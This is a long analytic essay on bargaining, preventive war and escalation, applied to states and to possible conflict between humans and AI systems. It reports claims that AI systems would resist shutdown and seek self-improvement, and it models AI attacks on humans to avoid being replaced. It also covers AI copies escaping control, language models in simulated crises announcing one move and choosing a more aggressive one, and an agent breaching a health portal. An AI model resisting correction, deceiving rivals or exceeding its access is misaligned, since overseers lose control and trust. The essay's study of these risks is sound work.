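This leaves both sides worse off. If the rising side gave up the whole yield now and 0.4 later, the declining side would get 1.4 instead of 1.3 and the rising side 0.6 instead of 0.5. But once the rising side is stronger, it will want to hand over only 0.2, and nobody can make it keep its promise. If the declining side's later chance of winning fell only to 0.45, waiting would be worth up to 1.35 to it, and peace would be possible.

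The result also depends on who sets the later terms. If the declining side could make the final offer in the second period, it could keep up to 0.4, because its rival expects only 0.6 from war, and waiting would then be worth up to 1.4. The declining state has this advantage in Powell's own model, but a large enough shift still causes war. If war would destroy a fifth of everything the states could share and both care about the future almost as much as the present, they fight when the declining state's chance of winning is about to drop by more than 0.25.

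Better information can't prevent this kind of war, since both sides in the example already know everything relevant. Powell argues that Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims, because it concluded that it would rather fight than satisfy him.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* mentions some possible cases of preventive action. Some scholars think Germany fought in 1914 to stop Russia's relative power from growing, and Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Statistical tests are difficult because they need a measure of how leaders expected power to change, and records of actual power don't provide one, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out.

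### The advantage of striking first

A similar problem arises when attacking first makes a side more likely to win. Suppose two evenly matched sides dispute a prize worth 1, and each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65, each side expects 0.55 from attacking first. These add up to 1.1, so no division of the prize will satisfy both. If striking first raises the chance only to 0.55, each side expects 0.45, and they can still agree on a division.

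A side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the opportunity to strike first, so its own chance of winning may drop from 0.65 to 0.35 even though neither side's forces have changed. Powell treats this as another shift in power.

Bargains themselves can also shift power. Whoever holds the Golan Heights, for example, has a military advantage in the next dispute. Fearon shows that states can settle such disputes through a series of small concessions if each one changes the balance only slightly. Powell adds that a sudden jump in strength, such as one gained by capturing a mountain pass, can lead to war.

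These examples suggest three ways to prevent war: slow the shift in power, reduce the advantage of striking first, or make peace more valuable.

### Slowing the shift

Goldstein expects large shifts in power between humans and AI systems. Developers keep adding data and computing power, which has improved models at a fairly predictable rate, but some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems may also help design better ones, so that each advance speeds up the next. He therefore suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting how much AI systems can improve other AI systems. The same reasoning applies to two states if one is about to gain a much better AI system than the other has.

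Leading AI developers have acknowledged the danger without agreeing to slow down. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risks of advanced AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not limit anyone's work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the notable dissenter among leaders of major AI companies. Salib and Goldstein think it might be wise to ban dangerous AI systems until developers can make them safe, but they see political, practical and geostrategic barriers to a ban.

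A developer or state that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up or overtake it, so slowing down can cause the kind of shift it was meant to prevent. A joint limit avoids this, but each party needs a way to verify that the others are complying. If the parties keep buying chips while the limit lasts, they could use all of those chips at once when it ends, and power would shift more suddenly than it would have without the limit.

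It is also unclear how slow a shift must be to preserve peace. In the two-period example, the declining side keeps the peace if its chance of winning falls by no more than 0.3. If the prize yielded 1 in each of ten further periods instead of one, that limit would drop to 0.03 before the next period. The longer an advantage from AI lasts, the slower the shift has to be, unless the weaker side keeps some influence over later terms.

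Limits on AI systems may themselves cause conflict. Goldstein points out that AI systems would want to improve themselves, since this would help with almost any goal. They would also have reason to resist an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a little of it would shift power slightly. But Fearon's result about small concessions suggests that a small shift may be tolerable, so gradual and visible steps might avoid the fight that a choice between unlimited improvement and none would cause.

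### Attack, defence and the threat of sabotage

Better defences can reduce the advantage of striking first. A surprise attack achieves less if the rival has backups in many places, because the attacker can't disable all of the rival's computers at once. The first-strike example becomes peaceful once a surprise attack adds no more than 0.1 to the attacker's chance of winning.

Defences help most when both sides have them. If only one side is well protected, it can attack with less fear of retaliation. An AI system that has spread copies of itself across the world is harder to destroy in a surprise attack, but it has also escaped human control.

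In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to building a system that would let it dominate the others, a rival could disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Since every state would expect sabotage, none should try to build such a system. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would be less likely to grow into a wider war.

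The option of sabotage could make waiting safer. If the declining side in the two-period example knew it could later delay its rival's project and keep its own chance of winning at 0.45, it wouldn't have to fight now.

Theory supports part of this idea. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* describes Monteiro's work with Alexandre Debs on states that choose whether to invest in military power. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, a state won't make one large enough to provoke a preventive war, so peace holds. Preventive war becomes possible when rivals are unsure what the state is doing. Rivals may be able to see a large data centre, but an improvement in software is much easier to hide. Much of the growth in AI power also comes from ordinary commercial investment, which a state may be unwilling to give up even if its rivals can see it.

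The main objection to the sabotage proposal is that it relies on threats to maintain stability. Every state would need to spy on its rivals' projects, prepare to attack them, and show that it was willing to do so. A state that wrongly suspected a bid for dominance might attack a harmless project, and the victim might retaliate. A state that can disable its rival's data centres can also extort concessions in return for leaving them alone.

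The threat also works only while data centres remain vulnerable. If a state starts to move its computers underground, its rivals have a reason to attack before the work is finished, because they will be unable to sabotage the computers afterwards. Deterrence by sabotage may still be better than an unrestrained race between states that can already attack each other's data centres. But it would be a poor permanent arrangement, because it makes better defences a provocation.

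### What makes peace worth keeping

Peace is worth less if the sides have to spend heavily to maintain it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell shows how such spending could lead to war even if neither side is growing stronger. Suppose two states each spend 0.15 a year on deterrence out of a combined income of 1, while war would permanently destroy 0.2 of that income but let the winner stop arming. Peace leaves 0.7 a year for the two states to share and war would leave 0.8, so at least one state would do better by fighting. An agreement to limit arms can therefore make peace more attractive by making it cheaper, as well as by slowing the shift in power.

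Trade can make peace more attractive too. Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as corporations can. They focus on systems with roughly human abilities, because weaker ones are easy to control and much stronger ones might have nothing to fear from humans.

An AI system currently belongs to its developer. A company whose system shares only 40 per cent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. Once replaced, the system could no longer pursue its own goals, so it has a reason to resist. The company gets the benefit of the shutdown, but everyone who might help enforce it shares the risk of retaliation.

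Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with the following payoffs, listing the humans' payoff first. An attack by humans includes shutting down or retraining the AI system, while an attack by the AI system permanently disempowers or destroys humans.

| | AI system attacks | AI system holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans hold back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

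This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack although both would prefer mutual restraint. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which assumes that attacking is better than waiting to defend oneself. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that different assumptions could lead to a different game, such as Chicken.

They reject some simpler remedies. Threatening to punish an AI system for bad behaviour won't deter it if it already expects to be shut down. Humans could promise not to shut it down, but they might break that promise as the system became more capable. A contract not to fight might also be broken, because if one party destroyed the other, there would be nobody left to sue and perhaps no court.

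Courts can, however, enforce small contracts. In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, a seller values some goods at 1 and the buyer values them at 6. If the buyer pays 3, each side ends up with 3 instead of 1. An enforceable contract keeps either side from cheating. An AI system could develop a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. Salib and Goldstein argue that, over many such trades, peace would become worth far more than anything either side could seize.

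### How much trade would be enough

In the table above, attacking a peaceful opponent gains 2,000 more than holding back. Peace is therefore the better choice only if trade is worth more than 2,000 to each side. If trade brought each side 200 a year, and both valued later years as much as the present one, trade would have to last more than ten years.

Even then, each side would still have to trust the other to hold back. Salib and Goldstein claim that trade could make cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side did. But if trade is valuable only while both sides hold back, a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If trade adds 2,500 to each side's payoff from peace, holding back is better only if the chance that the other side will also hold back exceeds two thirds. If trade adds 7,000, that chance only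 has to exceed one sixth. Larger gains from trade therefore make peace less fragile, but they don't remove the danger of mutual suspicion.

Another objection is that human work may become worthless to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Even an AI system that is better than humans at everything may gain by leaving some tasks to them, if its own time is more valuable elsewhere. Trade can therefore still benefit both sides, but the AI system might gain more by taking the land and energy that humans use. If it expects the value of trade to shrink, it also has less reason to preserve the relationship.

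The proposal could also speed up the shift in power. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to accumulate computing power gradually through contracts, instead of seizing it. This is more peaceful than a revolt, but it still makes the AI systems stronger, and humans who foresee this may attack before it happens. Limiting how fast AI systems can acquire computing power would reduce this danger, but also the gains from trade.

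Trade does less to discourage preventive war if the stronger side can later take the benefits. In the two-period example, suppose trade is worth 0.08 to the declining side in each period of peace. In the second period, the rising side can demand a larger share of the prize, so the declining side still gets only 0.2 in total. Waiting is then worth 1.28 to the declining side, so it fights. If enforceable rights protected its later gains from trade, waiting would be worth 1.36 and it would keep the peace. Contract and property rights therefore help only if they survive the shift in power, but Salib and Goldstein concede that neither side can commit not to capture or destroy the courts.

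Developers would also have reason to oppose the change, since they would lose their claim to everything their AI systems produce. Salib and Goldstein point out that their case doesn't require deciding whether AI systems are conscious. They defend the rights as a way to keep humans safe, which may make the rights easier to accept than ones granted purely for AI systems' benefit.

### Information and commitment between humans and AI systems

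Goldstein also supports trade, but he doubts that humans and AI systems would find it easy to agree on terms. To agree, each side needs a realistic estimate of its chances in a war. Tests of AI systems often measure how many questions they answer correctly, which is weak evidence of how they would fight. There has never been a war between humans and AI systems, and the weapons might be unfamiliar. Developers also understand little about how AI systems reach their decisions.

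Two sides that are uncertain about each other's strength could still reach a settlement if they made the same estimate. Goldstein expects their estimates to differ because AI systems and humans may analyse evidence differently. Some people may also refuse to believe that an AI system could be a serious opponent, and so see no reason to bargain with it. Both sides could bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when neither can measure the other's strength.

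Trade would make such mistakes less dangerous because it adds to the losses from war. In the earlier dispute, where combined losses from war were 0.25, the sides could settle if their combined overconfidence was no more than that. If war would also end trade worth 0.2 to each side, the limit would rise to 0.65. Goldstein also recommends making AI systems that reason more like humans and developing better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict. But a more accurate test could still lead to war if it revealed that one side was about to lose its advantage.

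Commitment problems are harder to solve with trade or tests. Goldstein worries about shifts in power, and also that humans and AI systems would lack the shared conventions that help human enemies limit a war. He suggests including AI systems in democratic institutions, or giving them a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. He hopes this would create borders both sides could recognise. A territory would also give the AI systems a base from which to grow stronger, and he does not explain how humans would keep that growth slow enough.

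### Settling claims in space early

Claims to resources in space could produce the same kind of conflict on a much larger scale. Baumann describes space as a "free-for-all" without a coherent global system of rules, and thinks this creates a risk of severe conflict. He wants a long-term framework that would lead to good outcomes if large-scale space colonisation becomes feasible. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as national territory, but it doesn't settle how future colonists should divide the resources there.

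Such a framework may be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be strongest. Suppose two states are equally likely to become the stronger one, and the stronger state could demand 0.8 of some resource. If they wait, each expects 0.5 on average. An even split now would give each the same 0.5 without the risk of war or of ending up with only 0.2. Once one state knows it is stronger, it has much less reason to accept an even split. Resources in space could also make their owner stronger in later disputes, as the Golan Heights do, so the first unregulated claims might lead to further demands.

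An early agreement has to survive the later shift in power. If each side would lose 0.1 of the disputed value by going to war, the stronger state will keep to an even split only while its chance of winning is no more than 0.6. Above that, it would do better by fighting or threatening to fight. Settling claims early is therefore most promising if the agreement gives the stronger side something to lose by breaking it, such as access to trade, or limits how far ahead any one side can get. Nobody yet knows which states, companies or AI systems would be able to colonise space, so the rules would have to apply to kinds of actor that don't exist today.

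## Slowing and interrupting escalation

Slower shifts in power give agents less reason to start a fight. But once two sides begin exchanging hostile acts, their responses to each other can turn a small dispute into a large one, even if neither wants that.

### Escalation as feedback

Suppose A answers each hostile act with 1.2 times its force and B answers with 0.9 times. Each full exchange then multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so ten exchanges more than double it. B may still believe that it is calming the dispute, because its response is always milder than the act that provoked it. If B lowers its factor to 0.8, each exchange multiplies the force by 0.96 and the conflict dies down slowly, with about two thirds of the original force remaining after ten exchanges.

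The conflict dies down when the product of the two factors is below 1, so even the milder side can end it by becoming milder. But if each side overestimates the force of the other's acts by 5 per cent, a product of 0.96 rises to about 1.06 and the conflict grows again.

The pace of the exchanges determines how much time people have to notice the problem. If each exchange multiplies the force by 1.08, the force takes about nine weeks to double at one exchange a week, but grows a hundredfold in a minute at one exchange a second.

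### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races as feedback of this kind. His equations are

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h.

Here x and y are the arms of two countries, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which they grow. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and α and β how much expense and fatigue hold it back. The constants g and h represent grievances, which make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that Richardson thought the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

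If B's arms stayed at y and A had no grievance, A's arms would settle at k/α times y. So k/α corresponds to A's factor of 1.2 in the example above, and l/β to B's 0.9. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that the two countries' arms settle into a stable balance if αβ > kl, that is, if the product of the two ratios is less than 1.

A stable balance can still involve a lot of weapons. Suppose that α, β, g and h are all 1, so that each country would hold 1 unit of arms if it ignored the other. With k = 1.2 and l = 0.8, the balance is 55 units for A and 45 for B. If B reacted less strongly, with l = 0.4, the balance would be about 4 and 3. Rivals that are only just stable can therefore end up with far fewer arms by reacting less.

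Smith also points out that an arms race among three countries can be unstable even when each pair would be stable alone. For example, if each country builds 0.6 times its rivals' combined arms, a race between two countries dies down because each builds less than the other has. But among three equally armed countries, each faces twice as many weapons and builds 1.2 times what a single rival has, so the race never stops. Testing AI agents only in pairs could miss the same problem.

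Richardson tested his equations on the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The growth in spending very closely fitted the straight line his equations predicted. The line also implied that a slightly smaller total in 1909, below about £195 million, would have led to disarmament.

But the line was based on only four points, and Smith explains that other causes could produce the same pattern. Each country's arms industry might drive its spending whatever its rivals do, or both countries might be reacting to a third country. Most surveys find little evidence of stable Richardson equations in military spending. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The equations are therefore more useful for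 explaining how reactions combine than for predicting a particular arms race.

### Automatic escalation in markets

Two programs on Amazon escalated in almost exactly this way in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers were each asking more than $1 million for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. According to his reconstruction, quoted in Adweek, the first seller set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the second's, and a few hours later the second set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Together the rules raised prices by about 27 per cent a day.

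Each rule made some sense on its own. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper. According to Druett (2011), Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's if anyone placed an order. But neither program checked whether anyone would pay the price. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reports that the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when the first seller noticed. Starting from $100, the two rules would have needed about 52 days to reach that price, so a person had plenty of time to step in. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral.

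The flash crash of 6 May 2010 left people much less time. A trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the level of the US stock market. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought these contracts and quickly resold them, which increased the volume and made the first program sell faster.

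Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME, said that sales of 1,100 contracts in the last half second of the fall pushed the price down by 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent. The exchange's software then halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. FIA, a futures industry association, explains that during such a halt traders can place new orders, which the exchange matches with the waiting sales.

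Prices stabilised and began to recover after the halt, even though the original program kept selling for more than five minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The halt seems to have helped by giving buyers time to arrive. The market didn't fully recover, as far fewer buy and sell orders than usual were waiting afterwards. At about the same time, individual shares also began to run short of buyers, and regulators later introduced pauses for those too. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee concluded that the five-second halt had worked well but might be too short after major news.

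An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, and a trader who stops doesn't give anyone else a chance to attack. Rival states have no comparable authority above them, so each has to trust the other to keep to a pause.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how AI systems behave when they choose the responses themselves. In 2024, Rivera and co-authors found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. That same year, Lamparth and co-authors found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models. Both summaries come from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which reports a longer set of simulations with later models.

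Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose an actual one, which could differ. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of them. With a small probability, the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action had changed knew that this was an accident.

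At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, and 76 per cent of games escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose it and twice because accidents made GPT-5.2's already extreme choices worse. No model chose any of the eight concession options. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

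Deadlines made a large difference to some models. Twelve games had a deadline in the scenario and nine did not. The win counts in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

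GPT-5.2's median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17 per cent of its games without one. Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline. A losing model with no later chance to recover sometimes gambled on a nuclear strike.

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The sample is also small, and the games rewarded winning. The results show that a model which seems restrained in one setting may behave very differently in another, but not how often AI systems would escalate in reality, where governments have many other things to protect. Newer models need their own tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control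 as well as escalation.

Communication was available in every game, so Payne's results can't show whether it helped. But they suggest that messages become less reliable as a crisis gets worse. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced in 84 per cent of cases at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, its action was more aggressive than its announcement 70 per cent of the time. A side that benefits from the confusion after an accident also has little reason to explain it, even if it has a channel for doing so. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now think it unpredictable, and that it could exploit this.

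Restraint alone did not bring peace in these games either. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. But when GPT-5.2 played other models, the same restraint led them to escalate, and it lost every game that had no deadline. Nuclear threats did not work well as a remedy, since after one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

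### Limits on automatic responses

A simple limit would prevent automated systems from responding with more force than was used against them. In the opening example, A's factor would fall from 1.2 to 1, each exchange would multiply the force by 0.9, and about a third of the original force would remain after ten exchanges. People could still order a stronger response, so the limit would leave most deterrence intact. But both sides would have to agree on how to measure force, which is hard when one disables computers and the other cuts off trade. If A's software rates B's attacks as 20 per cent more forceful than B's software does, a limit of 1 still lets A respond with 1.2 times the force B used by B's own measure.

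Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, in an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describe how AI agents for cyberattack and cyberdefence could drive each other to escalate. The attacking agent might learn that more aggressive attacks get it further into a network, while the defending agent might learn that striking back protects its network better than blocking intrusions. It would be useful to let the defending agent block traffic and disconnect computers immediately, but require it to get permission before striking back at another network.

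### Human approval before irreversible acts

The SIPRI essay notes that AI laboratories already use monitoring systems that call in a human when an agent crosses certain thresholds. These systems usually cover only one company's agents. No framework requires laboratories to test how their agents behave with those of other companies, so a threshold that works well for one agent may be too high or too low for two agents in conflict.

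Thresholds for single acts can also miss gradual escalation. If one side responds with 1.2 times the force of the act before it and the other with 0.9 times, the force is ten times its original level after 30 exchanges. A human should therefore have to approve further action once the force has grown by a certain amount in total, even if each step seems small.

Approval protects against mistakes only if the reviewer has the time and information to refuse. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of mistaken requests for an attack. If ten such requests arrive and the reviewer judges each independently, the chance that at least one gets through is still 65 per cent. A reviewer who sees only the agent's account of events may do worse, because all the requests may contain the same error.

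In Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Human control over the final decision still allows AI systems to interpret warnings and recommend a response, so a model that tends to recommend escalation could influence a president's decision.

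The 2024 statement also includes no way to verify compliance. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That exchange could help each government improve its own rules, but it would not let either check that the other's officers follow theirs. A promise of human approval also weakens the threat of automatic retaliation, so a government that relies on that threat may prefer to leave its rules unclear.

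### When delay rewards the faster side

Waiting for a human's approval may leave the slower side unable to respond at all. Suppose B's attack disables 5 per cent of A's remaining systems every minute, and A must wait ten minutes for approval to retaliate. A would lose about 40 per cent of its systems before it could act. If backups and better defences reduced the loss to 1 per cent a minute, A would lose about 10 per cent, and the delay would be much easier to accept.

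The faster side also benefits if it can keep what it seizes during the delay. A side can restore a blocked account after a review, but it can't retrieve a copied AI model or bring back people who have died. Delay is therefore safest where the victim can survive an attack, keep its ability to respond and reverse most of the damage. A one-sided pause may encourage an attack where striking first brings a large advantage.

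If both sides accept the same delay, neither becomes faster than the other, but each must be able to check that the other is waiting. A truce can also favour whichever side rearms faster. A pause with a fixed end creates a deadline, which Payne's results suggest could be dangerous for a side that expects to lose when fighting resumes. A pause that lasts until both sides agree to end it would avoid a last-minute gamble, but the side that benefits from it could refuse to end it.

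Delay can also destabilise an arms race, depending on what the countries delay. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) assume that governments react to past levels of both their rival's arms and their own. If the lag exceeds a threshold, an otherwise stable balance gives way to growing swings in arms levels. They also find that an earlier paper by Hill set this threshold three times too high. For the example with a balance of 55 and 45, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.8 years if the constants are measured per year.

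Faria and Martynyuk's conclusion that slow decisions make arms races worse depends on their model's assumption that a lag delays a country's restraint as well as its reaction to its rival. If each country restrained itself immediately and reacted late only to the other, a stable balance would stay stable however long the lag. A government should therefore use a pause to check recent events and cancel responses it no longer needs, because a pause that only delays an old order may do harm.

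### Hotlines and incident channels

A pause is more useful if the two sides can talk during it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain military movements. Neither wanted to fight the other in that war, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the hotline. A hotline also doesn't help if one side refuses to talk, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

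The United States and China took several years to agree on a channel for AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, they held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023, and a large American delegation went to Switzerland for further talks in 2024. The Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Interest revived in May 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

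ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese governments' September 2026 announcements of a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The announcements are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither explained how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that there was no starting date and that the governments had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share. The governments were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

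VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Australia has reported a similar cross-border incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and wants leaders to hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

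Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, since it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about. The governments would also need technical staff and an agreed threshold for warnings. Meeting these requirements could delay the channel, but would be useful even without it.

The harder problem is whether anyone will believe the messages. A state that attacked on purpose would also want to call it an accident, so the claim alone proves little. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is more convincing, because a deliberate attacker would lose surprise by sending it. The sender could also shut down the agent or share the agent's records to support its claim. But the records might reveal how the sender's AI systems work, and Triolo thinks that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on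 how it protects sensitive information.

### How many wars are accidents

Hotlines, pauses and human approval work best at preventing conflicts that nobody wants. Lin-Greenberg (2024) argues in *Wars are not accidents* that such conflicts are rare. Few wars have begun without leaders' authorisation, and leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. In January 2024 a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers without causing a war between the United States and Iran. Iran's large missile and drone attack on Israel that April did not lead to a full-scale war either.

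If this is right, the brakes have a limited effect. For example, if one war in ten begins by accident and better brakes would prevent half of those, they would prevent one war in twenty. The other wars would still happen, because a leader who has decided to fight can approve an attack, wait out a pause and lie on a hotline.

However, a deliberate war can still result from a spiral of escalation. A leader may authorise an attack because earlier exchanges have convinced them that the other side is about to strike. Interrupting those exchanges could prevent some deliberate wars. Lin-Greenberg himself thinks rivals need to communicate, directly or indirectly, to find a way out of a crisis.

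The historical record comes from a time when people made nearly all decisions about escalation. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and American policymakers chose not to retaliate. A system set to retaliate automatically would have removed that choice.

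## Reducing the harm when a threat is carried out

Laws, inspections and measures to slow escalation will sometimes fail, and some agents will then carry out their threats. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reduce the damage when this happens. This is difficult because a threat gets its force from the damage it would do. If a target becomes harder to hurt in one way, the threatener can look for another. The proposals therefore try to change only what happens when bargaining fails, without altering either side's bargaining position.

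### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals give threateners something harmless to target. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term a year later.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a case in which Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and Alice may still pay him. But if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, she stays alive. People can't easily adopt such a surrogate goal at will, but developers might build one into an AI system.

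In the earlier illustration, the threatener gains 10 if the target yields, loses 4 by carrying out the threat and loses 1 by binding itself. Suppose the target yields with probability 0.4 and the threatened harm is 100. The threatener expects to gain 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 0.6, so it makes the threat. On average, the target loses 60 from the threat being carried out and 4 from yielding.

Now suppose the target adopts a harmless surrogate goal, and the threatener loses only 3.9 by carrying out a threat against that goal. The threatener expects to gain 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3.9 − 1 = 0.66, so it threatens the surrogate goal instead. The target still loses 4 on average by yielding, but it avoids the loss of 60.

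Surrogate goals don't prevent extortion, and they do nothing against an agent that wants to cause harm for its own sake. But they need not weaken deterrence, because an aggressor with a surrogate goal would fear harmless retaliation against that goal as much as retaliation that causes real harm.

### What makes a threatener switch

The threatener switches to surrogate threats only if the target is about as likely to yield to them as to the original threat. With the figures above, the target's rate of yielding can fall by less than half a percentage point, to about 39.6 per cent, before the threatener goes back to the original threat. The target will be tempted to refuse more often because refusing no longer leads to real harm, but it would then lose its protection.

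Making the surrogate threat less costly to carry out would widen the margin but make threats more attractive. If carrying it out cost 3, the threatener would switch to it even if the target yielded only 36 per cent of the time. But if the target still yielded 40 per cent of the time, the threatener's expected profit would double from 0.6 to 1.2, which might attract other threateners.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* that the agent could instead become slightly less willing to yield to real threats. If it yielded to them 39 per cent of the time, the threatener's payoff would be 0.46 from a real threat and 0.6 from a surrogate threat, even if carrying out either threat reduced its payoff by the same amount. However, a threatener that overlooks the surrogate will carry out real threats slightly more often.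 Baumann also worries that threateners may punish a target for adopting a surrogate goal that leaves the threateners worse off. They would harm what the target already values to deter it from adopting the surrogate.

The threatener must also believe that the surrogate goal is genuine. Once Alice cares about the sphere, she has a reason to hide this from Bob, so she should announce the change before she makes it. For AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation agenda suggests zero-knowledge proofs that reveal the surrogate goal without revealing how the agent would respond to a threat. If the threatener still doubts the surrogate goal, it will threaten the original one. The agent still cares about the original goal, so it is no worse off than before.

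It is hard to match the threatener's losses from carrying out the two threats when only the threatener knows what those losses would be. Baumann (2019) models this problem in *Surrogate goals and private information*, counting damage to the threatener's reputation and the reactions of third parties among the losses. A threatener that would lose 3.5 by carrying out the original threat has no reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead if it would lose 3.9 by carrying out that threat. The losses can also change. For example, better mining could make platinum cheaper, and a threat that requires platinum would then be easier to carry out. Baumann recommends a surrogate goal whose vulnerability rises and falls with that of the original goal.

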